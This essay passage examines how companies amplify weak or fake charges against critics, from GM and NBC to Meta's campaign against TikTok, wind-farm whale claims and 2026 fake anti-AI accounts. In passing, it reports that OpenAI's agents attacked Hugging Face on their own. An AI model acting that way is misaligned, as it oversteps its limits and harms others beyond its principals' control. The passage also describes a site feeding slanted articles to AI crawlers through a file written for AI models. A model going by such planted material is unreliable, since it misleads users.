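On 17 October 1994, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña announced an initial finding that the trucks were defective. He said about 150 people had died in fires after crashes they could otherwise have survived. GM replied that the trucks met the federal fuel-safety standard, and the regulator agreed that they did. The extra danger to any one driver was small. The regulator expected about five more deaths in 1994 among several million trucks than if the trucks had performed like Ford's.

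On 2 December, Peña dropped the case without a recall, and GM agreed to provide about $51 million for safety programmes such as fire research and child car seats. The formal agreement, which appears in NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation* (1995), made several of GM's payments conditional on similar spending by the government. *GM Pickups* (1995), a newsletter article hostile to the settlement, called the commitment "illusory".

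This retreat had little to do with *Dateline*. By September 1993, the regulator's staff had recommended closing the case, because they thought the trucks were only slightly more dangerous than their rivals and the risk was not "unreasonable". Peña overruled them, and then faced a costly court case that he might lose. Carmakers and members of Congress complained to the White House, which wanted to stay on good terms with the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Model for Government-Big 3 Relations?* (1994). The settlement cancelled a public meeting, due four days later, at which more than 30 burn victims or their relatives planned to appear.

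The bad test therefore seems to have done little damage among officials, who had read better tests. They could reject the case for a recall on its merits and for political reasons. Viewers had only the programme to judge by. Goodale argued in *Communications and Media Law* that most of the segment dealt with more than 100 lawsuits against GM and the testimony of a former expert witness for the company, and that this made a very strong case. None of that evidence depended on the rockets, but after the apology attention centred on them.

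GM was also lucky with the timing. Five days before the press conference, an Atlanta jury had ordered it to pay $105.2 million to the parents of a teenager who died when his pickup burned. Pearce said GM had decided to sue NBC before the verdict. Whatever the reason, the subject changed from the teenager's death to a dishonest television programme. The Holmes Report's *GM Fights Back Against Explosive Media Coverage* (1993) quotes a corporate communications executive who called GM's response heroic "regardless of whether the trucks explode or not". This change of subject is what makes a weak man argument fallacious, and the executive, an onlooker, made it unprompted.

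In March 1993, the Pew Research Center's *NBC's Believability Burned* (1993) reported that the public found NBC News less believable after the admission. This result concerns trust in NBC and does not show that anyone came to think the trucks were safe. When Peña announced his finding 20 months after the apology, the Los Angeles Times' *Government Takes Aim at GM Pickups* (1994) still reminded readers about the rocket engines used in the test. GM may have found it easier to refuse the recall in April 1993 because it had just humiliated NBC, but no one has shown this.

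### When planting pays

GM got everything that Team Themis had offered its clients, without forging anything. It could also explain in public how it had found the error, in an investigation that took nearly 12 weeks and led from a journalist's tip to the X-rays. A company that plants a false report has to hide how it knows the report is false. If the battery company proves the engineer's document a forgery the morning after she publishes it, journalists may ask how it did so that quickly. Speed alone is weak evidence that the company planted the document, though, because a company can recognise a forged version of its own memo by checking its files.

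A forger also needs a flaw that the critic will miss but the public will understand. Suppose the fake battery report carries a date on which the laboratory was closed. That is easy to explain on television, but the plan works only if the engineer doesn't call the laboratory and find out.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Say the company gains 1 if she publishes the forgery and loses 10 if she traces it to the company. She catches it before publication with probability c, and she can trace half of the forgeries she catches. The company's expected gain is then

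(1 − c) × 1 − c × 0.5 × 10 = 1 − 6c

If she catches one forgery in 20, the company gains 0.7 on average, and a forgery costs almost nothing to make. If she catches half, the company loses 2 on average. It breaks even if she catches one in six. The true break-even rate is probably lower, since someone may also trace a forgery after she has published it.

A company caught planting a forgery loses a lot, because the forgery is a better story than the one the engineer was working on. It also gives people a reason to think that her real tests worried the company. The contractors in Team Themis lost a partnership and had to apologise for a plan that nobody had carried out. The agents who deceived Bennewitz were less likely to be caught, because the people they were dealing with would not call an air base to check a report of lights.

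Careful checking is not always enough in a large organisation. The correspondent on the *Dateline* report raised some objections to the crash test with her producers before the broadcast, but they went ahead. Mentioning the igniters in a single sentence would have removed most of GM's case for deception, though it would not have corrected the errors about the speed and the tank.

Checking documents has drawbacks that an industry can also exploit. A campaign that fears forgeries may hold back a genuine leaked document until after the vote it concerns, and people with real documents may stop sending them to a campaign that seems unsafe. Team Themis had thought of the second effect. On its WikiLeaks slide, it also proposed spreading stories that the site could not protect its sources, and predicted that if people believed this, "they are done".

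## Companies that promoted weak charges against a rival technology

A firm that sells diesel generators would also have a reason to pay for clips by the man with the video channel. If homeowners believe that batteries affect their dreams, some will buy a generator. The payment would look just like one from the battery company for the same clips, but the generator firm would want viewers to believe him.

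### Meta and TikTok

In March 2022, the Washington Post published emails from Targeted Victory, a large Republican consulting firm that Meta was paying to turn Americans against TikTok. The Chinese-owned app was drawing teenagers away from Meta's Facebook and Instagram. *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022), The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the Post article, quotes a director of the firm who wanted to spread the message that TikTok was "the real threat" and Meta only "the current punching bag".

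Targeted Victory hired dozens of public relations firms to place stories and opinion pieces around the country, especially in key congressional districts. On 12 March, the Denver Post printed a letter the firm had helped to arrange, from a "concerned" new parent. The letter said TikTok harmed children's mental health and praised Colorado's attorney general for joining an investigation of the company. The firm also placed letters praising Facebook, without mentioning that Meta was paying for the campaign.

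The staff kept a document called "Bad TikTok Clips" that linked to local news reports about dangerous teenage trends, and urged their partners to promote these stories. Two of the trends were supposed challenges for schoolchildren. In "devious licks", pupils stole or vandalised school property. In "slap a teacher", they were meant to hit a school employee and film it.

The Post reported that both rumours had started on Facebook, but it seems to have been wrong about "devious licks". The Media Manipulation Casebook's detailed case study *Slap a Teacher* traces that trend to a TikTok video of stolen face masks from 1 September 2021. Pupils across the country then filmed themselves taking soap dispensers and even toilets. The hashtag had more than 235 million views by the time TikTok banned it two weeks later.

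The "slap a teacher" challenge never existed on TikTok. That September, a Californian pupil gave a teacher a list of pranks, one for each month of the school year. A school principal posted the list to a private Facebook group on 22 September, and the same evening an Idaho police officer posted a typed version to his 42,000 Facebook followers. The adults who shared the list apparently didn't look for the challenge on TikTok.

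Connecticut's attorney general and a New York congressman believed the rumour, and both wrote to TikTok's chief executive about it. The Casebook's researchers reviewed 103 articles that mentioned the challenge. All 41 articles published before a podcast thoroughly debunked the rumour on 28 October treated the challenge as real, as did 20 published afterwards.

The dates suggest that Targeted Victory amplified the rumour when it was already spreading well, although the Casebook credits the firm with turning it into a viral campaign. The firm promoted a Hawaiian news report that apparently dates from 4 October, the day the attorney general wrote his letter. By the next day, California's largest teachers' union had issued a warning and television stations in several states had covered the story.

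Meta confirmed that it had hired Targeted Victory, and its spokesman said all platforms should face scrutiny "consistent with their growing success". Zac Moffatt, Targeted Victory's chief executive, said he was proud of the work, according to Associated Press' *Meta paid a consulting firm to sling mud at TikTok* (2022). Neither statement addressed the nonexistent challenge. TikTok said it was "deeply concerned" about false stories that could cause real harm. Moffatt later became one of the two heads of the super PAC Leading the Future, as Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports.

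The emails show that the firm wanted the public to believe these charges, but not that anyone at Meta or Targeted Victory knew "slap a teacher" was false. They also show a second aim, since one staffer offered a "bonus point" for suggesting that lawmakers' current proposals had the wrong focus. A scare about TikTok could therefore help Meta by occupying legislators, even if they later learned it was baseless.

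After the Post's article, the president of a national teachers' union accused Facebook of promoting the "Devious Licks hoax". The thefts were real and had started on TikTok. By paying to spread a true charge alongside a false one, Meta made it easier for people to dismiss both.

### Offshore wind and whales

About a dozen dead whales washed ashore in New Jersey and New York between early December 2022 and mid-February 2023. Wind developers were using sound to survey the seabed off New Jersey at the time, and opponents of wind farms blamed the surveys.

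By late February, three federal agencies had rejected the link between offshore wind and whale deaths, according to Shore Daily News' *Marine Mammal Agency says no evidence whale deaths are due to offshore* (2023). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases the seabed to developers, said that fishing gear and collisions with ships were the leading causes of death among the whales examined. Humpback whales had been dying in unusual numbers since 2016. Fieseler reports in *The man behind the fall of offshore wind* that examiners found injuries from ships or fishing gear on 40% of the humpbacks they inspected, and that the rest were too decomposed to show a cause.

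That left many deaths unexplained, and opponents used the uncertainty to argue against wind projects. The Maryland congressman Andy Harris called for a moratorium until someone could definitively prove that the projects were not contributing to the deaths, according to Maryland Matters' *Wind and whales*, but nobody could prove that by examining a decomposed whale.

David Stevenson of the Caesar Rodney Institute, a conservative think tank in Delaware, did more than anyone else to organise the opposition. Early in 2023, he advised a conference of climate sceptics to focus the campaign on whales. Fieseler, who attended, says Stevenson accepted that ships were the biggest threat to whales in the area, but thought the potential for harm could be a powerful argument in court and with the public. This is close to an admission that he chose the argument for its appeal. He did not claim then that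 surveys had killed any whales, but he did in 2024, citing two reports that no journal had reviewed. A Duke University scientist studying the effects of wind farms on wildlife rejected the reports' conclusions.

Stevenson's allies were less cautious. A leader of Protect Our Coast NJ, a local group that Stevenson had helped set up as a nonprofit, appeared on Fox News as the network blamed the surveys for the deaths. His coalition, the American Coalition for Ocean Protection, and two groups that had received coal industry money jointly advertised a "save the whales" website on billboards in Atlantic City, according to *Caesar Rodney Institute*, a profile by the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog that supports clean energy.

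The same profile lists fossil-fuel donations to Stevenson's institute. The trade association of American oil refiners gave it $10,000 in 2019 and again in 2020. A group that the refiners also funded gave another $15,000. These gifts were small, arrived at least two years before the whale deaths and went to an institute that worked on many other subjects. The gifts show that refiners supported an opponent of offshore wind, but not that refiners paid for the claim about whales.

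Larger figures are harder to interpret. *Against the Wind*, an undergraduate report from Brown University's Climate and Development Lab, found that six donors with fossil-fuel interests gave $16.3 million to members of Stevenson's coalition between 2017 and 2021. The trade magazine WorkBoat cited a total of $72 million that had gone "into the opposition movement". But the donors were giving to think tanks with many other causes, and the coalition did not appear in public until 2021. Stevenson never came close to raising the $500,000 he wanted for lawsuits, which suggests that he did not have millions to spend on fighting wind farms. He did tell Fieseler that a later study by the lab was fairly accurate about who was involved.

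There is better evidence that some of these groups did not care much about whales. The Intercept (2021) reported that several had earlier demanded faster approval of oil drilling in the same waters. Companies usually search for oil with airguns, which can reach 260 decibels at the source, compared with 212 for the sonar in wind surveys, according to The Biodiversity Consultancy (2025). Decibels are logarithmic, so the loudest airguns emit roughly 60,000 times as much sound energy. Someone who sincerely thought wind surveys were killing whales should have been far more worried about drilling. Local residents had not necessarily supported drilling, so this is not evidence that they were insincere.

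The whale story could change how people answered a poll about wind farms. FDU Poll's *New Jersey Wants to Halt Development of Off-Shore Wind Farms* (2023) describes a survey of 817 residents, who each heard one of two randomly chosen versions of a question. When the question didn't mention whales, 42% wanted wind development to continue and 33% wanted it to stop. When it mentioned dead whales and dolphins, 28% wanted development to continue and 46% wanted it to stop.

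The pollsters told respondents only that "no one is sure why" the animals had died, although they said their question had noted that there was no known link between the deaths and the wind farms. They then gave respondents the argument for stopping development and none for continuing it. The poll therefore shows how a sympathetic mention of the charge can affect opinion, but not whether the charge would still persuade people after a rebuttal.

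It also does not show that whale deaths caused the long-term fall in support for wind power. Mentioning the deaths cut support by 24 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans. But between 2019 and August 2023, support fell from 69% to 28% among Republicans and only from 79% to 76% among Democrats, according to the Monmouth University Poll (2023). If the whale story had been the main cause, support among Democrats should have fallen much more. Monmouth also found that 45% of residents thought wind development was definitely or probably contributing to the deaths, and that these people were much less likely to support it. Some of them may have turned against wind power first and come to believe the story afterwards.

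The wind industry's later troubles had several causes. In autumn 2023, the Danish developer Ørsted abandoned two large projects off New Jersey, blaming interest rates and supply problems. President Trump, who had disliked wind farms since failing to stop one near his Scottish golf course, paused federal permits in January 2025. Stevenson and his allies then asked the government to halt projects already under construction, citing the risk to whales. By the end of the year, the government had ordered a halt to all five offshore wind projects under construction, but for Revolution Wind, the interior secretary talked about attacks by underwater drones.

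Opponents' lawsuits may prove more useful to the government than the claims about whales. *Trump admin finds yet another way to attack offshore wind* (Gallucci, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government sided with groups such as ACK for Whales and asked courts to let it reconsider permits. In the ACK for Whales case, the government justified its request by saying that the original approval had not properly explained how the project complied with the law on offshore development. But opponents have not stopped the industry altogether. *Vineyard Wind and Revolution Wind Reach Complete Buildout* (Genter, 2026) reports that all 127 turbines at the two projects were operating by November.

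### Oil money and the opponents of nuclear power

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng wrote that oil companies had "worked for years to create fear of nuclear energy", and warned that exaggerated fears could hold back AI in the same way. Ng gave no source, but people who make this claim often cite the founding of Friends of the Earth.

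David Brower started that group in 1969, after the Sierra Club, an older conservation organisation, forced him out. *Robert O. Anderson* (Adams, 2013) reports that Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, gave Brower $200,000 in 1970. Another account puts the gift at $80,000 in 1969. Brower's biographer, Tom Turner, has acknowledged that Anderson made a major contribution. *Atomic Show #256*, a page on the pro-nuclear website Atomic Insights, reports that Turner could not explain why Anderson contributed, and said only that the two men had no personal relationship.

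Adams, who also supports nuclear power, relied on a book by F. William Engdahl. The book makes the much larger claim that Anderson and his company sent millions of dollars through a foundation to groups chosen to attack nuclear energy. The gift to Brower doesn't prove this claim, which would need evidence such as foundation records or letters.

Brower's opposition predated the gift and was one of the reasons he had lost his job at the Sierra Club. The wider movement was also older than the gift. FoundSF's *Battle for Bodega Bay* recounts how Californians fought a nuclear plant that PG&E wanted to build there in the early 1960s. Anderson's money may have helped Brower reach more people, but he would have been saying much the same thing without it.

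Friends of the Earth was also an odd choice if Anderson wanted to hurt a competitor of oil, because his money also paid for an attack on the oil industry. Atlantic Richfield and Exxon had discovered a huge oilfield at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska in 1968. Soon after its founding, Friends of the Earth won an injunction against a plan to bury the pipeline that would carry Alaska's oil, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Friends of the Earth* (1994).

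The order of events also matters in the dispute over wind farms. Protect Our Coast NJ (2022) published a list of gifts from wind developers to conservation groups and presented them as conflicts of interest. One group on the list received $50,000 from a developer in December 2021 but, according to its entry, had supported offshore wind since at least 2009.

A payment for a particular message is much stronger evidence. In the early 1990s, cement kilns burned hazardous waste as fuel and charged about a third of what commercial incinerators did. *Hidden Agendas* (Forrest 2010) recounts that six incinerator companies formed an association, which paid the American Lung Association and several of its state branches $150,000 to speak out against the kilns. The charity was also supposed to say that the incinerators' emissions were safe. The association argued that kilns faced looser rules than incinerators,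 although a 1991 regulation had made the rules for kilns stricter. The payers' commercial motive is clear from what they asked the charity to say.

### The risk of being believed

A battery company that makes the man with the video channel famous is assuming that viewers will laugh at him. Wind developers could easily have been wrong about this. In New Jersey, hearing about the dead whales turned a nine-point lead for wind power into an 18-point deficit. A developer that secretly promoted the story to embarrass its critics might have helped them instead.

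People had already seen some of the evidence, dead whales on the beach and soap dispensers missing from school toilets, so they needed only someone to blame. A claim about dreams seems safer to promote, but a customer who starts sleeping badly after getting a new battery may take that as evidence for it.

The company also cannot control who repeats the charge. Principals, police officers and a teachers' union passed on the rumour about slapping teachers, and each made it more believable to the next person. People may still believe a charge after it has been rebutted. Six months after three federal agencies had rejected the link between wind surveys and whale deaths, nearly half of New Jersey's residents still thought wind development was probably or definitely to blame.

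This makes it hard to infer a payer's purpose from a payment, especially if the payer sells both batteries and generators. In the TikTok case, the purpose is clear from the Targeted Victory emails, because a staffer wrote down the alarming headline the firm hoped to see. With only a bank record, someone could have argued that Meta had spread a false story about a school prank to make TikTok's critics look gullible.

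## The fake AI doomer accounts of 2026

In the spring of 2026, an account called "John Doomer" posted on X as an opponent of AI. Its owner predicted an AI apocalypse within 12 months and called supporters of the technology "assimilated". He also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies' headquarters to sabotage the air conditioning in their data centres.

In early June, Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston reported in Lorenz's newsletter, User Mag, that the account was connected to Build American AI, the dark-money group whose marketing agency had offered Lorenz money to warn about Chinese AI. If they are right, the AI industry's political network paid for an invented, ridiculous critic instead of finding a real one to promote.

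### The posts

Lorenz and Johnston connected two accounts to the group. "Doomers are dumb" openly mocked AI's critics, while John Doomer pretended to be one of them. Obsolete, which quotes the investigation at length, includes John Doomer's most alarming posts. In one, he answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Some American gun owners put that phrase on signs to warn burglars that they would shoot before calling the police. In another post, he compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a caterpillar that kills insects and wears pieces of their bodies as armour.

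Much of this reads like parody. Dryer lint is a silly weapon, and few sincere campaigners would call themselves John Doomer when "doomer" is usually an insult. Whoever wrote the posts could say they were satire that nobody was meant to believe. That defence is reasonable for the lint but weaker for the picture of the rifle, because real extremists post similar pictures and someone who saw it on its own would have had little reason to think it was a joke. Satirists are often anonymous, but if an industry group pays one to pose as its opponent, readers need to know about the payment to recognise the satire.

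An angry, sincere opponent of AI could have written all of these posts, so the case against Build American AI depends on the evidence connecting it to the account.

### Who paid for the accounts

Reports on the investigation differ in how much they claim. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, published a newsletter titled *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. The title states that the super PAC paid for the posts. (A false flag is an act someone carries out so that people will blame an opponent.) The text is more cautious and describes a network of accounts "tied to people connected to" Leading the Future, which could be true even if nobody behind the accounts was paid.

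Johnston has since written that Build American AI admitted paying a vendor for the accounts, while a later reporter wrote that nobody has confirmed who paid. That reporter may only have meant that no invoice or bank record was available. The payment is probably real, because Johnston's statement is more specific and a political group has little reason to admit falsely to something so embarrassing. But Johnston is not a neutral witness. In April, Johnston wrote in Model Republic that the same political network had set up an anonymous account to attack Johnston personally, with AI-generated posts made to look like grassroots opposition. Nobody has proved that Build American AI ordered the picture of the rifle, and paying for the accounts would not show that it did, since a client can hire a vendor to run some funny accounts and never read the posts.

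The Tech Oversight Project also reported that almost everyone who shared the network's posts had some connection to Leading the Future. They included Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, and Jason Kwon, a senior executive at OpenAI. People share jokes they didn't help write, so this does not show that either man knew who ran the accounts. It is harder to explain why so few others shared the posts, since an audience the accounts had found on their own should have included people outside the super PAC's circle.

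The newsletter also doesn't identify which posts the two men shared, which matters because an industry executive who shares a joke from "Doomers are dumb" is only being rude about his opponents, while one who shared John Doomer's rifle post as an example of what those opponents are like would be helping the deception, knowingly or not. The newsletter's examples of the network's content are attacks on critics, including memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock those critics. These sound more like posts from "Doomers are dumb" than from John Doomer.

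Build American AI had used outside firms for covert work before. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) summarises Lorenz's earlier article, which reported that vendors approached "left-of-center" influencers on the group's behalf. Obsolete adds that Johnston found pornographic bot accounts, all named Melanie, boosting posts from organisations that Leading the Future backed. The bots prove little, since anyone can buy bots to boost anyone's posts. The influencer campaign is more relevant because it shows the group was willing to have strangers deliver its message without naming the group.

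### Leading the Future's donors and OpenAI

Critics of the accounts often attribute them to OpenAI. The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is another backer. The Tech Oversight Project calculated in 2026 that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million of the $75 million raised by then. Higher reported totals, such as $125 million, probably include pledges.

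OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In a June statement on its political work, the company said that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity and that it neither directed the super PAC nor had "visibility into their operations".

Few people in Washington seem to have accepted the distinction. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy there, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. The *New York Times* reporter Teddy Schleifer explained that a company might like this arrangement because it can take credit for an executive's donation if the donation proves useful, and can say that he and his wife gave it on their own if it causes trouble.

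The best evidence against OpenAI concerns the super PAC's origins. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in initial conversations in 2025 about the need to help shape industry-friendly policies. *WIRED* reported that Lehane helped set up the super PAC. Lehane said he was "not involved" in its daily work and had given it no feedback since it began. Brockman told *WIRED* that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which seems inconsistent with their being purely personal. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that as he understood it, Lehane could shut the super PAC down in its current form, and asked people to correct him if he was wrong. Obsolete notes that nobody did, but silence on social media is poor evidence because a company's lawyers would probably advise everyone not to reply.

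This makes OpenAI's leaders partly responsible for the super PAC's existence, but it does not show that they knew about John Doomer. Brockman's disclosed gift went to Leading the Future, while the accounts have been connected to Build American AI, and a vendor apparently did the work. If Kwon shared one of the posts, at least one senior person at OpenAI had seen the network's output, but anyone else with an X account could have seen it too.

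Obsolete suggests that the distance between OpenAI and the super PAC is deliberate. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, and some at OpenAI dislike their leaders' opposition to regulation, so the company would benefit if its staff did not feel responsible for what the super PAC did. This is plausible, but Obsolete is inferring intent from who benefits. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" has instead said that the super PAC and the company's policy staff hold opposite positions on some issues. If so, the super PAC may be pursuing the interests of its donors as a group, some of whom have invested in many AI companies.

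### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, someone attacked Altman's home, and several people associated with Leading the Future blamed inflammatory language about AI. John Doomer had posted the picture of the rifle two weeks earlier. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, a group in the same political network was paying for the kind of language its allies then condemned.

That is a serious charge of hypocrisy, and it does not depend on any connection between the post and the attack. *Bleeding the Future*, by the ChatGPT boycott campaign QuitGPT, goes further and alleges that the super PAC ran the account "to frame activists and call for political violence". The passages in Obsolete do not suggest that the attacker had seen the post, or that whoever wrote it expected an attack. The evidence about John Doomer is nothing like that in the case of Fran Trutt, whose arrest U.S. Surgical publicized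 after people working for its contractor had lent her the money for her bombs and driven her to the scene.

The industry's allies were looking for extremists before the attack. In February, an invented reporter called Michael Chen asked PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, to comment on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". The same invented reporter wrote to Nathan Calvin of Encode in April. After the attack, Chen's publication condemned PauseAI and accused AI safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

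Someone could honestly have worried about extremism in February, and the attack would have seemed to prove them right. A person who believes a company is about to kill everyone has an obvious motive for violence, and campaigners who spread that belief should expect questions about it. But the same is true of any warning about a great danger, including correct ones. If the engineer's tests show the batteries could burn down apartment blocks, and one of her readers throws a brick through the chief executive's window, the batteries are still just as dangerous. But the official deciding on the fire-safety rule may find it harder to meet with the engineer that week.

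Violence weakens a cause in a different way from predicting an apocalypse or mailing lint. People can laugh at a crank and still listen to everyone else who shares his cause. Violence makes the whole cause feel dangerous to associate with, and an opponent can demand that each member denounce the violence. Members who refuse appear to approve of it, but if they comply, they accept that it is now the subject.

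### The Wire by Acutus

Michael Chen's publication, The Wire by Acutus, made this kind of demand in an article about John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who campaigns on AI safety. Sherman had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus looked up the clients of his video production firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast, and named them all. It reported that it had asked each client whether it knew about his remarks and planned to keep working with him. None agreed to comment, but one reportedly "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. The article also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's nonprofit, complaining that she "did not denounce the calls for violence".

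According to Model Republic, Sherman's remark was a prediction, although a listener might reasonably have heard some approval in it. Describing it as a call for violence exaggerated it. Even so, Acutus had a real critic who had said something careless in public, which is much more useful to an industry than an invented critic. Nobody could expose Sherman as a fake, and he could not deny having made the remark. The article also threatened his income, which a sockpuppet cannot do.

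Acutus began publishing on 29 December 2025 and had put out 94 articles by late April. Johnston ran them through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classified only three as entirely human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also read the code the site sent to every visitor's browser, which showed how the articles were made. An operator entered a topic, background for the AI and suggested questions, then pressed a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Software called an "AI interviewer" appears to have collected quotations by email, which would explain why Chen offered Calvin only a written exchange. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, answered Acutus's questions and wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have helped "a number of independent journalists".

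The site then had an AI review each draft. The operator typically dealt with all of its objections within 44 seconds and published the article 10 seconds later. In 42 of the 94 cases, the operator published the article even though the AI's overall verdict was that it needed revision.

When Johnston first reported this, the connection to Leading the Future was circumstantial. Only four posts on X had ever linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes without mentioning any relationship. Novus's clients included Targeted Victory, the consultancy from Meta's campaign against TikTok, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. These connections could all be innocent, since public relations firms have many clients, and they show only that some of the people involved knew each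 other.

The super PAC, Leading the Future, blamed an outside vendor in its reply. That made the case much stronger because it confirmed that someone paid by the super PAC had been using Acutus, though not that the super PAC had ordered or read any of the articles.

Only about 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI. Others favoured drug companies, estate agents, cinemas, the cryptocurrency industry and several Republican candidates for the Senate. According to Johnston, more than a third read like paid advocacy for one interest or another. An editor would be unlikely to choose that mixture of subjects, which resembles a public relations firm's client list. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling Acutus "OpenAI's news site". Most likely, someone was selling favourable articles to anyone who would pay, and the AI industry's consultants were among the customers.

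Hardly anyone read the site's articles. Apart from the four posts on X, Johnston found almost no mention of the site. But its main audience may have been AI models. The site gave AI companies' web crawlers permission to copy its pages, and it included a file, written for AI models, that described its contents as "independent journalism". If a chatbot drew on the article about PauseAI, its answer to a legislator's assistant might link the group to extremism without naming the source. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be an easy way to reach people who would never have visited the site, and they wouldn't see a strange web address that might make them suspicious.

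### What the accounts achieved

John Doomer's audience was probably also small. If nearly everyone sharing the network's posts worked with or for Leading the Future, most of the people who saw them already disliked AI's critics. A joke like that can entertain allies and perhaps harden their opinions, but it cannot give many undecided people their first impression of the AI safety movement.

After its exposure, the John Doomer account, which was supposed to embarrass the industry's opponents, became one of their best arguments. QuitGPT has assembled more than 50 organisations, including the progressive group Indivisible and the climate group Sunrise, to ask politicians to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future. The campaign's stated aim is to make the super PAC "toxic", and John Doomer is one of the first things QuitGPT's website mentions. The Tech Oversight Project told candidates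 to expect questions about why they had accepted endorsements from a group that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock its critics. However, QuitGPT was already campaigning against OpenAI and would have found other reasons to attack the super PAC.

Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. Hashim and Irwin wrote in mid-October that the super PAC was "in dire straits" and that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. The scandal in June may not be the reason for the lack of donations. The super PAC's largest donors had already given a great deal, and they may have stopped because its candidates were struggling or because the public wanted regulation. The filings also don't cover donations made after 30 September. The super PAC's new sister committee, Building the Future, reported no donations either, but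 soon spent $400,000 on a race in South Carolina.

Public opinion did not move the way the people behind the accounts presumably wanted. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites September polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% of the electorate thought that AI executives who warned of danger were telling the truth. John Doomer had plainly not discredited such fears. But the polls came just after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own. Events that large would have hidden any effect of two small accounts. The polls also covered the danger and not the people who campaign against it, and someone can fear AI while still thinking that AI safety groups are full of men with rifles.

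Elections are even less informative. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored a law on the safety of powerful AI models, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future campaigned against him, but attacks by an unpopular industry can help their target. Lorenz and Johnston published their investigation about three weeks before the Democratic primary on 23 June. John Doomer could have made some voters distrust people who worry about AI, while the exposure could have made others sympathise with Bores, and the election result would combine both effects. In the same weeks, the state legislature unanimously passed a bill Bores had sponsored to protect children from harmful chatbots, which gave voters another reason to think about him and AI.

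Any effect on votes would also be hard to measure because it would probably be small. If 80,000 people voted in a primary, 4,000 of them had seen John Doomer's posts, and the posts persuaded one in 50 of those to abandon a candidate, the candidate would lose 80 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are invented, and 4,000 is a generous audience for an account that few outsiders shared. A good poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not reliably detect even a change 30 times as large. The vote count would be exact, but nobody knows what it would have been without the posts.

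The November midterms add hundreds of other races and much more advertising. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. One advertisement told Utah voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. Another, in Texas, praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to either advertisement were probably thinking about Trump. The industry's money could therefore decide a race without changing anyone's opinion of AI or its critics.

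## Are warnings of human extinction promoted to avoid regulation?

John Doomer ridiculed the fear that AI will kill everyone. Some critics of the AI industry, however, accuse AI companies of wanting people to take this fear seriously because it helps the companies escape or shape regulation.

Suppose the president of the battery company tells legislators that its next model could one day destroy a city. Investors conclude that the battery must be very powerful. Legislators forget about the fire-safety rule for batteries already in people's homes and set up a commission on the danger to cities. The company's staff advise the commission because few others understand the design. This would be a form of steering, since the warning leads critics and officials towards a concern that is harmless to the company.

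*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists what AI companies are said to gain from talk of extinction. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts investment and gives their executives a large say in new rules. It lets them call for regulation while avoiding rules on less powerful systems, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Academics who discuss extinction in good faith may therefore be helping the companies without meaning to.

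### Four versions of the charge

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophes to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril compares this to the way cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. That May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

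The linguist Emily Bender sees the warnings as part of the sales pitch. In a passage quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), she calls "AI" a marketing term that helps companies dodge accountability by making machines sound like autonomous thinkers. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue similarly in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that a company claiming its technology could destroy civilization is also advertising its "immense power".

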